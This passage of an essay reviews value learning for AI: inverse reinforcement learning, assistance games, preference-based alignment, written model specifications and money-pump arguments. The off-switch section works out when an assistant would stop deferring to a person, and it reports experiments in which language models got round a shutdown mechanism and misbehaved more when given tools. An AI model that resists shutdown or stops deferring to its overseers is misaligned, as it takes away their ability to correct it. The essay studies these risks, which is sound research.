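3. The anti-rational account is the rational one with a minus sign in front of the rewards and another in front of the planner, so the two are almost the same length.
4. A sensible account has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how big the mistakes are. This makes it longer, because the behaviour doesn't contain that information.

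To illustrate the fourth step, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a shopper would have to separate, for each product, what it was worth to them from the effect of the digits.

The first three steps are close to a proof, as long as the programming language isn't contrived. The fourth is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. But even without it, we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

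People nevertheless infer one another's wishes constantly, and often agree about what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they didn't get from observation. One might be that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want. But these assumptions vary. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. In a study of Allais's choices between lotteries, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

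In practice the result is less alarming than it sounds, since nobody would design an assistant to assume that Maria wants the opposite of whatever she pursues. But it does show that somebody has to supply assumptions about human error, and that data on behaviour can't confirm them. Whoever chooses those assumptions has some influence over which values the machine finds.

### Wrong assumptions about error

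The method usually assumes that people's mistakes are random, and it can go badly wrong when they are systematic, as many are. Suppose Sam wants to be asleep by eleven and, on reflection, values sleep one point above watching videos. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with those values would stay up for videos on about 27% of nights, but Sam does so on 90%. A machine that assumes random errors would estimate that Sam values videos 2.2 points more than sleep, and might queue up another one. Another hundred nights like these would make the machine more confident in this wrong estimate.

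The computer scientist Owain Evans and colleagues have tried to infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as a tendency to give the near future too much weight. A machine using their method could infer that Sam prefers sleep. It could also misjudge Alex, who has the same habits but loves late films, and switch off a film that Alex was right to watch.

There may be other clues, such as an app that Sam installed to block videos after eleven. The app is good evidence if Sam's judgment is better when installing it in the afternoon than when overriding it at midnight. Most people would accept that, but it is another normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. They also mention a promising attempt that starts by assuming that errors are random, then lets a flexible model of the planner adapt to the systematic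 ones.

### Assistance games

So far the machine has only watched. An assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, puts the person and the machine in the same situation and gives them the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it observes the human.

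Benavoli and colleagues list the three principles that Russell later drew from this work:

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The principles leave open whose preferences count, and whether the machine should follow what people want now or what they would want if they knew more.

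Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, explain why assistance games could improve on RLHF. The people who rate a chatbot's replies can misjudge them, so RLHF can reward a reply for seeming helpful. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so fooling the person doesn't increase it. RLHF also usually scores one reply at a time, which discourages clarifying questions, since the benefit of a question may only come several messages later. Benavoli and colleagues prove that honest answers are always best for the person in their basic version of the game, though someone who expects to make a mistake later might do better by misleading the machine.

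Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that facts about behaviour don't establish what ought to happen. Someone may choose an option out of conviction, on a whim or because they misunderstood the question. Assistance games handle this by assuming that the person has a utility function and using behaviour to estimate it, but that assumption is itself a claim about values. Spizzirri is right about this, and Armstrong and Mindermann would agree. Spizzirri also argues that Berlin's pluralism shows the assumption is false. That follows only if some options are incomparable or on a par, because people can have a utility function even if their values lack a common unit.

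### The off switch

The best-known argument for assistance games concerns whether a machine would let someone turn it off. Consider an assistant that has found you a flat and could sign the lease on your behalf. There is a 60% chance that the flat suits you, which would be worth +10, and a 40% chance that it doesn't, which would be worth −10. The assistant can sign at once, do nothing, or show you the lease first and let you switch it off if you object. Doing nothing is worth 0. The other two options are worth

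signing: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2,

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is better because you would stop only the bad lease. The assistant therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, since you would decide whether to use it based on information the assistant needs.

This assumes that you never make a mistake. Suppose that with probability e you reject a flat that suits you or accept one that doesn't. Deferring is then worth

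0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

If you are wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5 and is still the best option. At 40%, it is worth 2, the same as signing. Above 40%, the assistant does better by signing without asking you.

Deferring also becomes less attractive as the assistant learns more about you. If p is the probability that the flat suits you, signing is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so deferring is best only while p is between e and 1 − e.

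| Probability that the flat suits you | Sign at once | Defer to a faultless person | Defer to someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The assistant should stop consulting someone who errs 10% of the time once it is more than 90% sure. The benefit of deferring even to a faultless person shrinks towards zero as the assistant becomes more certain. If an interruption reduces utility by 0.5, the assistant should stop consulting that person too once it is more than 95% sure.

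Benavoli and colleagues prove similar results for a machine that learns a whole utility function from someone's choices. If the machine has no uncertainty, deferring to an error-prone person is never its best option. If communication itself lowers utility, deferring to a person who never errs isn't its best option either. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine saw 30 imperfect choices and then had to act, do nothing or defer. When it used only its single best estimate of the person's utilities, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. Methods that tracked uncertainty sometimes deferred, and rough approximations led to much the same decisions as a more exact calculation. They advise against building assistants on single estimates.

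A supporter of assistance games can defend fading deference when the assistant is correctly 99% sure, because your mistakes will then do more harm than its own. Fading deference is a problem when the assistant is wrongly sure. If it puts the chance at 99% when the true figure is 60%, it will sign and get an average of 2, though consulting someone who errs 10% of the time would have been worth 5. This could easily happen if its designers left your real values out of the possibilities it considers, or if it misread your habits as it misread Sam's. People want an off switch largely for cases like these, where the argument gives them the least protection.

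Garber and colleagues raise the related problem that the original result can fail if the person and the machine have different beliefs about the world, even when the machine is right about the person's tastes. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it to future work. They separately propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over the task, which has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the machine being unsure about the task.

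Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes got round a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Developers hadn't trained these models through assistance games, so the experiment is evidence of the problem but doesn't test whether such training would solve it.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

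Designers can also apply this kind of uncertainty to rewards they write themselves. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a machine should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the setting they had in mind.

For example, the designer of a delivery robot might reward it for staying on paths and penalise it for crossing lawns. The robot trains in a yard with no wet cement, so the designer never thinks about cement. Taken literally, the reward includes no penalty for driving through it. But the designer would have written the same reward whether they were indifferent to this or hated it. The reward is therefore very little evidence of what the designer wants around wet cement, and the robot should be unsure whether to avoid it.

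Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the cement. If crossing the cement is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected utility will take the short cut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the method with a cautious planner that gives more weight to the bad possibilities. The same caution would keep the robot off a harmless new footbridge, unless it could ask someone.

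### Forced choices

People's apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone can look irrational to a machine because they had to choose between options they can't rank.

Lisbon scored 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scored 5 and 8. Someone choosing between them might give cost a weight of about 55%, but the weight will vary a little from one occasion to the next. If it typically varies by ten percentage points (one standard deviation), it will fall below 50% about 31% of the time, and the person will then pick Barcelona instead of Lisbon. No weight would lead the same person to choose a city that scored 4 on both.

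A machine that assumes a single utility function would record all of this as a preference for Lisbon with frequent errors. In the lease example, someone who seems to err 31% of the time loses the final say once the assistant is more than 69% sure. So the person could lose control for reporting a preference they never had, because the form didn't let them say they couldn't choose.

Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that two options are incomparable, and have the machine learn several utility functions. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the alternatives. They also expect such a machine to defer more often, because several functions are harder to learn than one. But when no option is better on every function, their machine takes no action, which would be a serious drawback in a self-driving car.

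They call current methods of alignment "flawed from the start" because people who compare chatbot replies usually have to pick one. This seems too strong. Their proof assumes that the person's weights vary in a particular way, and its conclusion that deferring is never the best option holds only for a machine that also ignores its own uncertainty. A machine that keeps track of its uncertainty would still defer in some cases, but not all. Still, adding an answer for incomparable replies to the form would take little effort, and it would let researchers find out how common they are.

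### Actions as messages

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them can act in ways that make their wishes clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses toy blocks to show that whether this works depends on how the machine interprets the person's actions.

A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants a shape whose next block has to go at the side. The robot starts with a 75% probability that the person wants an L shape instead, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. It also assumes that the person chooses moves as if building alone. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the L would do that half the time, and someone who wanted the other shape would do it every time, so the robot's probability for the other shape becomes

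(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%.

The L is still more likely, so the robot completes it by putting a block on top. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have completed the L with a block at the side. The person cannot stop the robot from building the wrong shape. The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the L is above two thirds, even if the robot assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

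Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot interpret a move as a message. Someone who wanted the L could have made that obvious by starting with a block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the other shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for the best possible cooperation in games where each goal has its own distinctive move. Earlier researchers worried that such a robot would misinterpret a person who wasn't trying to send a message. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot at least responds to what people do, so people can steer it. That is an advantage, but someone who wanted an L and happened to start at the side would still get the wrong shape.

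### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for tiny problems, usually with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. Only the player can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player wants while helping to build it.

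A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting from acting. Their program, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the player's next move, then searches through possible sequences of actions, as AlphaZero does in Go. Using a simulated player, they compared it with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper.

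| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. It learned from corrections too, removing the other misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with full RLHF, which they say is hard to apply to a game where a single step left or right means little on its own.

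The simulated player had to make human mistakes, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared several versions with recordings of five people. After three minutes, simulated players that only pursued the goal had built about 80% of a house, while real people had built 25%. Players that only imitated the recordings were too slow, at around 9%. Players that combined imitation with planning reached 26% and produced the best assistants overall.

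This answers the worry about false assumptions well, but it depended on knowing the goal. Because the researchers had given each person a plan of the house, they could see which actions were mistakes. Nobody can give a machine a similar plan of a person's values, which was Armstrong and Mindermann's point. The experiment is strong evidence that assistance games can work on large problems when somebody has defined the goal exactly, but much weaker evidence about goals that people struggle to define.

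### When an assistant should ask

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train a language model this way. Chat messages would be the moves, one model would play the user, and another would judge whether the user's task got done. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) later applied the theory to language models without further training. In its method, REVOIR, the model lists several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each guess and estimates how much the answer would improve the result. The model asks the question only if the improvement is worth the user's time.

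Asking isn't always best, as the lease example shows. If asking a question lowers utility by 0.5, consulting a person who makes no mistakes is worth 5.5. If that person can cancel a bad lease the next day with a loss of 1, signing at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5.6, so the assistant should sign and let them correct it. In a test with ambiguous questions by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct an answer afterwards. It needed fewer clarifications in total, while the other methods they compared needed more.

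In another test, an assistant had to cook in a simulated kitchen for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR examples of some people's preferences. It then satisfied 59% of those people's preferences, and 56% for people who weren't in the examples. A model trained specially to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

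Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the effort improving an answer based on their first interpretation of the request. But language models played the users in these tests, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that trials with real people should come next.

### How close an assistant can get

Even a perfect model of human error wouldn't make assistance games easy to solve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. What the person wants may change between rounds. In each round the person acts, knowing what they currently want, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. The pair have to develop a shared code that lets the assistant infer from each action what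 to do, but the person's actions also have to be useful in themselves.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for this game. In the long run, the pair earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed code would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction, unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

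The 63% guarantee is for the worst case, and many real tasks may be far easier. But it requires the person to follow a learning procedure of their own and to keep using each code long enough for the assistant to learn it, which real users are unlikely to do deliberately.

One alternative is to help people without working out what they want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing and coding assistant that fills in only the text that a language model finds predictable, and stops where the text becomes hard to predict. The assistant writes the routine code, and the programmer makes the design decisions. Because it doesn't have to infer the programmer's goal, it avoids most of the problems that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. But it can't help with tasks that depend on knowing what someone wants, such as finding Maria a flat.

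## The case against taking preferences as the target

An assistant finding Maria a flat would still need a reason to act on her preferences, even if it knew them perfectly. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that most attempts to turn values into numbers go wrong by taking preferences as the target, before anyone chooses weights or fits a model. On their view, a preference is the result of weighing reasons. People can weigh reasons badly or lack important facts, and some have learned not to hope for much.

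### Six flats for Maria

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a machine could aim to follow, all of which can differ from one another. Suppose Maria asks an assistant for the cheapest flat near her office. She hasn't heard that the office will move across the city in spring. She also has asthma, but she doesn't let it affect where she lives.

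| Target | What the machine does | The flat it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Maria tells it to do | The cheapest near the office, which has no heating |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | The cheapest near the office that is fit to live in |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | A dearer one by the park, like every flat she has rented |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | One on a busy road beside the new office |
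| Interests | What is objectively best for her | A subsidised one with clean air, which she could get only by lying about her income |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | The healthiest one she can rent honestly |

Hardly anyone wants a machine to follow instructions literally. King Midas got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. Following intentions is better, but people can intend something harmful or mistaken, and a fast machine will have to make choices that nobody has formed an intention about.

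Revealed preferences can be inferred from plentiful data on behaviour, but that data covers only choices people have actually faced, so it is a poor guide to emergencies. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, sometimes through ignorance or addiction, and that they have preferences, some malicious, about how others should live. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that someone can click on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing the choice.

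Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others. Suppose Ana and Ben earn the same, and a housing agency has one dry flat and one damp one. Ana has always lived with damp and would pay £10 a month extra to avoid it. Ben never has, and would pay £50. If the agency satisfies the stronger preference, Ben gets the dry flat and Ana gets another damp one because she is used to damp.

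More information would correct Maria's mistake about her office, but it might not change Ana's mind, because she may already know exactly what damp does to people's lungs and still not expect better. Gabriel makes the general point by citing the philosopher David Hume, who held that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a harmful one. Informed preferences also can't be observed directly in people's behaviour, so a designer has to decide how to correct the preferences people actually show.

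Aiming at people's interests would help Ana. People disagree about what makes a life go well, but Gabriel thinks the disagreement is fairly narrow, since most accept that health, education and relationships are part of it. But stealing can be in someone's interest, so Gabriel prefers moral principles, which can give people wide freedom to direct a machine while protecting everyone else. These principles would have to be people's beliefs about what is right, and because those beliefs differ, Gabriel wants a fair procedure for choosing among them.

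A designer could still use a utility function, scoring the flats by how good they are for Maria's health or by how well they meet a moral standard. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from a person's own preferences. If her preferences aren't the target, somebody else, perhaps a doctor, has to judge which gambles are better for her, and the theorem gives no reason to trust that person's judgment over hers.

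### Four theses about preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues extend the criticism to the whole theory behind current methods. They attribute four theses to what they call the preferentist approach, and say that most work on alignment (getting AI systems to act according to human values) assumes at least two of them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the claim that **people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function**. They object that people make systematic errors and leave some options unranked, and that a preference shows which option someone favours but not why. Two tenants may prefer the same flat, one for its light and the other because it is near a sick parent. If the parent recovers, you need to know the tenants' reasons to predict which of them will want to move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model a decision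 in three stages. Someone choosing a flat first evaluates each one separately for cost, light and commute, then weighs these against each other for that particular decision, possibly leaving some pairs of flats unranked, and finally acts.

They also suggest treating many human errors as sensible shortcuts for people with limited time and memory. This would rule out the anti-rational Maria, but only by adding the kind of assumption about human error that Armstrong and Mindermann said somebody has to supply.

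Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the argument that AI systems should maximise expected utility because rational agents do. They deny that rationality requires a complete ranking of options. They add that many utility functions would take an impossible amount of computation to maximise, and that the theory provides no standard for which preferences are acceptable, since someone who consistently prefers cruelty can satisfy every axiom.

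Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an alternative, a machine that behaves like a tool. It would rank all the outcomes within a task but would not rank outcomes across different tasks. Suppose an assistant gets one point for each request it completes, and in an hour it can complete twenty easy requests or two hard ones. An assistant that maximises its total would gain by steering people towards easy requests. Leaving outcomes from different requests unranked would remove that incentive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

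Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine serving one person should not simply aim to satisfy that person's preferences, because preferences change, and not only through learning. Someone may take up an art, adopt a new way of life or become addicted. A machine that serves only current preferences could do well by shifting them towards something easier to satisfy, while one that combines past, present and future preferences needs a weight for each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would aim instead at the ideal of a good assistant. When the person faced a hard choice, such an assistant would help them understand the options without pretending to know which was better. It would consider the person's deeper values as well as their latest request, and it might refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow jobs like buying groceries, where people usually know how much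 quality they would give up for a lower price.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine serving many people should not aim to satisfy their combined preferences, because the preferences researchers collect may not be the ones that matter. If you ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, most may say yes, but they might answer differently if asked whether such a model should exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose a separate standard for each kind of system, suited to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects. Copyright holders, for example, might be able to veto the copying of their work.

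Standards of this kind are easiest to find for roles that already exist. Doctors and accountants have professional rules that a medical or tax system could adopt. A general-purpose assistant does parts of many jobs, and no profession has written rules for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't settle what the rules should be and that society will have to decide.

A defender of preferences could reply that people who agree on a standard are expressing a preference for it. That seems right, but people negotiating a standard have to give one another reasons, and they can reject a preference that nobody can justify. A system that simply satisfies the preferences it finds doesn't check whether they can be justified.

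### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, checked how common the preference-based approach is. They chose four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it says whose values it means. Each question had two possible answers, plus "not applicable".

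| What the papers do | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Don't say which people's values they mean | 91% | 80% |
| Don't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Describe values without their social context | 66% | 53% |
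| Treat values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

Only 9% of the papers based values on principles instead of preferences. Smart and colleagues conclude that the field has adopted a theory of human nature from economics, mostly without saying so.

The last two rows are weak evidence, since the annotators agreed only about half the time. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the rates they list for individual questions average about 70%. The sample is also skewed, because papers that cite work on human feedback are likely to use such feedback, which usually means collecting preferences and maximising a score. Smart and colleagues themselves say the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising. The review is therefore good evidence about one large branch of alignment research and weaker evidence about the rest.

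Even so, about four in five papers on aligning AI with values don't say what values are. Their methods may still work, but without a definition, a reader can't tell whether a system that scores well has learned someone's values or only the habits of the people who rated it. In one of the four starting papers, the developers acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

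### Principles in ordinary language

Developers can also write down what they want in ordinary sentences. In Constitutional AI, a method the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model drafts a reply, criticises it using a written principle and revises it. The developers train the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of replies using the principles, and the developers train a reward model on the results. Anthropic drew some of its principles from the United Nations Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

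OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), adds that current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, and that OpenAI is exploring new ways to train them on it.

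The Spec combines several of Gabriel's targets. It rejects literal obedience but also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about their later opinion as a decision they have already made. In Maria's case, her informed preferences guide what the assistant tells her, so it mentions that her office is moving, but she decides which flat to take.

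The Spec also contains a chain of command. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Users can override many of the lower-level rules, but not those at the top level. This resembles lexical priority, except that it mostly ranks people and their instructions. It settles disagreements between users and developers, but helps less when two of the five values conflict and nobody has given a relevant instruction.

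### Turning principles back into a score

Mowshowitz says that few people would object to any of the five values, but that they are "frequently in conflict". Suppose a man who must speak at his father's funeral in an hour asks a model whether his speech is any good, and the speech is poor. Honesty favours telling him so, and care favours helping him through the next hour. Spizzirri makes the same complaint about constitutions that require a model to be both helpful and harmless, arguing that they describe the conflict without resolving it.

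Training then turns the conflict between frankness and tact into a number. If the model that compares replies picks the frank one in 73% of such cases, a Bradley–Terry reward model will score frankness one point higher than tact. Nobody chose that difference, which came from the wording of the principles and the tendencies of the comparing model. Spizzirri thinks this is worse than choosing weights openly, because the trade-off ends up inside a neural network where even the designers can't read it.

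One answer, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that people who rate replies are usually judging whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not which reply they would like for themselves. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, so the score is only an estimate, as an exam mark is an estimate of what a student knows. Developers can compare the score with the written standard and correct it when the two differ. A model trained with a score also needn't calculate that score each time it replies.

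This works well when the standard has an answer. For the funeral speech it may not have one, in which case the raters have nothing to estimate and their choices create the standard.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, by the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026), offers a way to defend written principles even when they leave a case open. It compares AI models to judges, who regularly face cases that statutes and precedents don't settle. A judge has to balance competing interests and then gives reasons, and the decision guides later cases. Legal systems therefore build up a partial ranking of values case by case, in a form people can read, and don't need a complete one in advance.

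The comparison supports written principles only if developers supply something like precedents, by publishing hard cases, saying how a model should decide them and explaining why. The Model Spec does include examples, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. If that is right, readers can learn little from the examples about how OpenAI ranks its five values. They would learn much more from a case in which the model should be honest even though the honest answer is clearly less caring.

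### Whether every fixed statement of values fails

Spizzirri's wider argument, called the specification trap, applies to written constitutions as well as reward functions. It draws on the gap between what people do and what they ought to do, and on Berlin's claim that some values have no common measure. Spizzirri adds that a powerful system changes the world in which people defined its values, so the definitions stop fitting.

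Spizzirri illustrates this with consent. Developers train an assistant to get a user's approval before it does anything important. Over time the user comes to trust the assistant, partly because trusting users are easier to help and so training favoured behaviour that builds trust. The user now approves things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets consent as its developers defined it, but that definition no longer protects anyone, because the developers hadn't imagined this kind of approval.

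Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. Collecting more data about people's choices doesn't help if the choices reflect conflicting values. Keeping the values separate doesn't help for long if their meanings shift. Retraining updates the definitions, but they then stay fixed until the next retraining. Spizzirri wants a system that can revise both its objective and its understanding of the concepts in that objective through continuing contact with people.

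Spizzirri concludes that fixed specifications become less reliable as systems grow more capable and act more independently, which is a narrower claim than the name suggests. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor, and says the argument doesn't prove that none could ever work for an autonomous system.

A system that kept revising its values would still face the gap between what people do and what they ought to do, as Spizzirri admits, and would still have to choose when values conflict. So neither that gap nor the lack of a common measure counts specifically against fixed statements of values. If some values have no common measure, several rankings may be acceptable, and a fixed one could be among them.

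Shifts in meaning are a problem, and they seem to be a worse one for a reward model than for a written principle. The principle "Don't mislead people" applies to a persuasive but false account of a machine's reasoning, even if nobody had that case in mind when writing it. Courts apply old constitutions to new technology in a similar way. But someone has to interpret the principle, and if a trained model does, its understanding of "mislead" may also be out of date.

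How much this matters depends on how quickly meanings shift compared with how often developers revise the text. Spizzirri grants that frequent updates can keep the gap tolerable, but expects capable systems to exploit it faster than developers can close it. Spizzirri cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which leading models misbehaved more often when they had tools and could act on their own. The experiments show that good behaviour in ordinary tests may not carry over to such settings, but they didn't include a system with open-ended values, so they can't show that one would do better.

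Spizzirri acknowledges that such a system might drift away from human values or learn them from people who were manipulating it, but argues that researchers could watch for this as psychologists follow children's moral development. The consent example gives a reason to doubt that. The assistant went wrong through continuing contact with its users, and if it had revised its idea of consent during that contact, it would have learned from people who already trusted it too much. A fixed rule that a second person must approve large payments would have protected them better.

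## Whether capable agents must rank every outcome

A value pluralist thinks a sensible person can leave some options unranked, and Benavoli and colleagues would like machines to do the same. Many writers on AI safety have argued that a highly capable agent couldn't go on leaving options unranked. If its preferences didn't fit a utility function, they say, it could make a series of trades that left it worse off by its own standards, and a capable agent wouldn't let that happen. Such a series is called a money pump, because the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free.

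### A circle of contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, starts with a job offer in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer A to B and B to C because the better title is worth $500 to you each time. But you prefer C to A because $1,000 is too much to give up. You hold A. You pay the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B and $20 to swap B for A. You now have the contract you started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer you the same trades again.

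If you know all the offers in advance, you can escape. You can see that you would accept the last swap, so accepting the second one would lead back to A at a higher cost. You prefer C to that, so you stop at C. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to let you keep A for $20 and leave you alone. If you refuse, the dean will offer you B in exchange for A, and if you refuse that, C in exchange for A. You work backwards:

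1. At the last offer you would take C, because you prefer it to A.
2. At the second offer you would therefore be choosing between B and C, so you would take B.
3. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. You prefer A to B even at a cost of $20, so you pay.

You could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, and you knew that when you paid.

Gustafsson doesn't suggest that such deans are common. One possible situation is enough for the argument, because it assumes that whether you are rational can't depend on whom you happen to meet. That is a reasonable standard for rationality, but to predict how real machines will behave, we also need to know how often they will face such offers.

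### Losing a museum pass

Now suppose your preferences are incomplete instead of circular. You have a ticket to Lisbon that includes a free museum pass (A+). You prefer it to the same ticket without the pass (A), but you can't rank a ticket to Barcelona (B) against either. Someone offers you B for A+, and you accept. They then offer you A for B, and you accept that too. Neither swap went against your preferences, but you have lost the pass.

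If you had been indifferent between A+ and Barcelona, you would have preferred Barcelona to A and refused the second swap. The loss was possible only because of the gap in your preferences. But unlike the professor, whose preferences forced the payment, you didn't have to accept either swap and could just as well have kept Barcelona.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a policy that removes the danger. Under this policy, you never choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. If you have given up A+, you may keep Barcelona, but you may not take A.

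Thornley argues that a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you turned down won't make you act against a preference, provided you know the offers in advance and your strict preferences are transitive. If it did, it would forbid some option X because you had turned down a better option W, and leave you with an option Y that you liked less than X. Y would then also be worse than W. But if you had looked ahead, you would have seen this and not turned W down.

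A drawback of this policy is that your choices depend on your history. Two travellers with identical tastes hold tickets to Barcelona, and someone offers each a plain ticket to Lisbon. The one who once had the museum pass must refuse, while the other may accept. A machine that followed the policy would need a record of the options it had passed up, and an observer who didn't know its history could easily mistake its refusal for a preference.

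The policy may also gradually remove the gaps it was meant to protect. After giving up A+ for Barcelona, you act as if you rank Barcelona equal to A+ and above A. Each further choice can fill another gap, an effect known as trammelling. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal rule under which an agent with gaps compares whole plans and avoids foreseeable losses. A reader objected in a comment on the article that this only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan. Even so, an agent's final ranking can depend on what it happened to choose, so nobody could have worked it out from the agent's original preferences.

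Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also denies that rationality requires a complete ranking. Bradley requires only that preferences contain no circle in which each option is at least as good as the next and the last is better than the first. According to Wang, many decision theorists now think a theory of rationality should allow for unranked options, though some economists still describe them as "bounded rationality".

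### Gustafsson's defence of completeness

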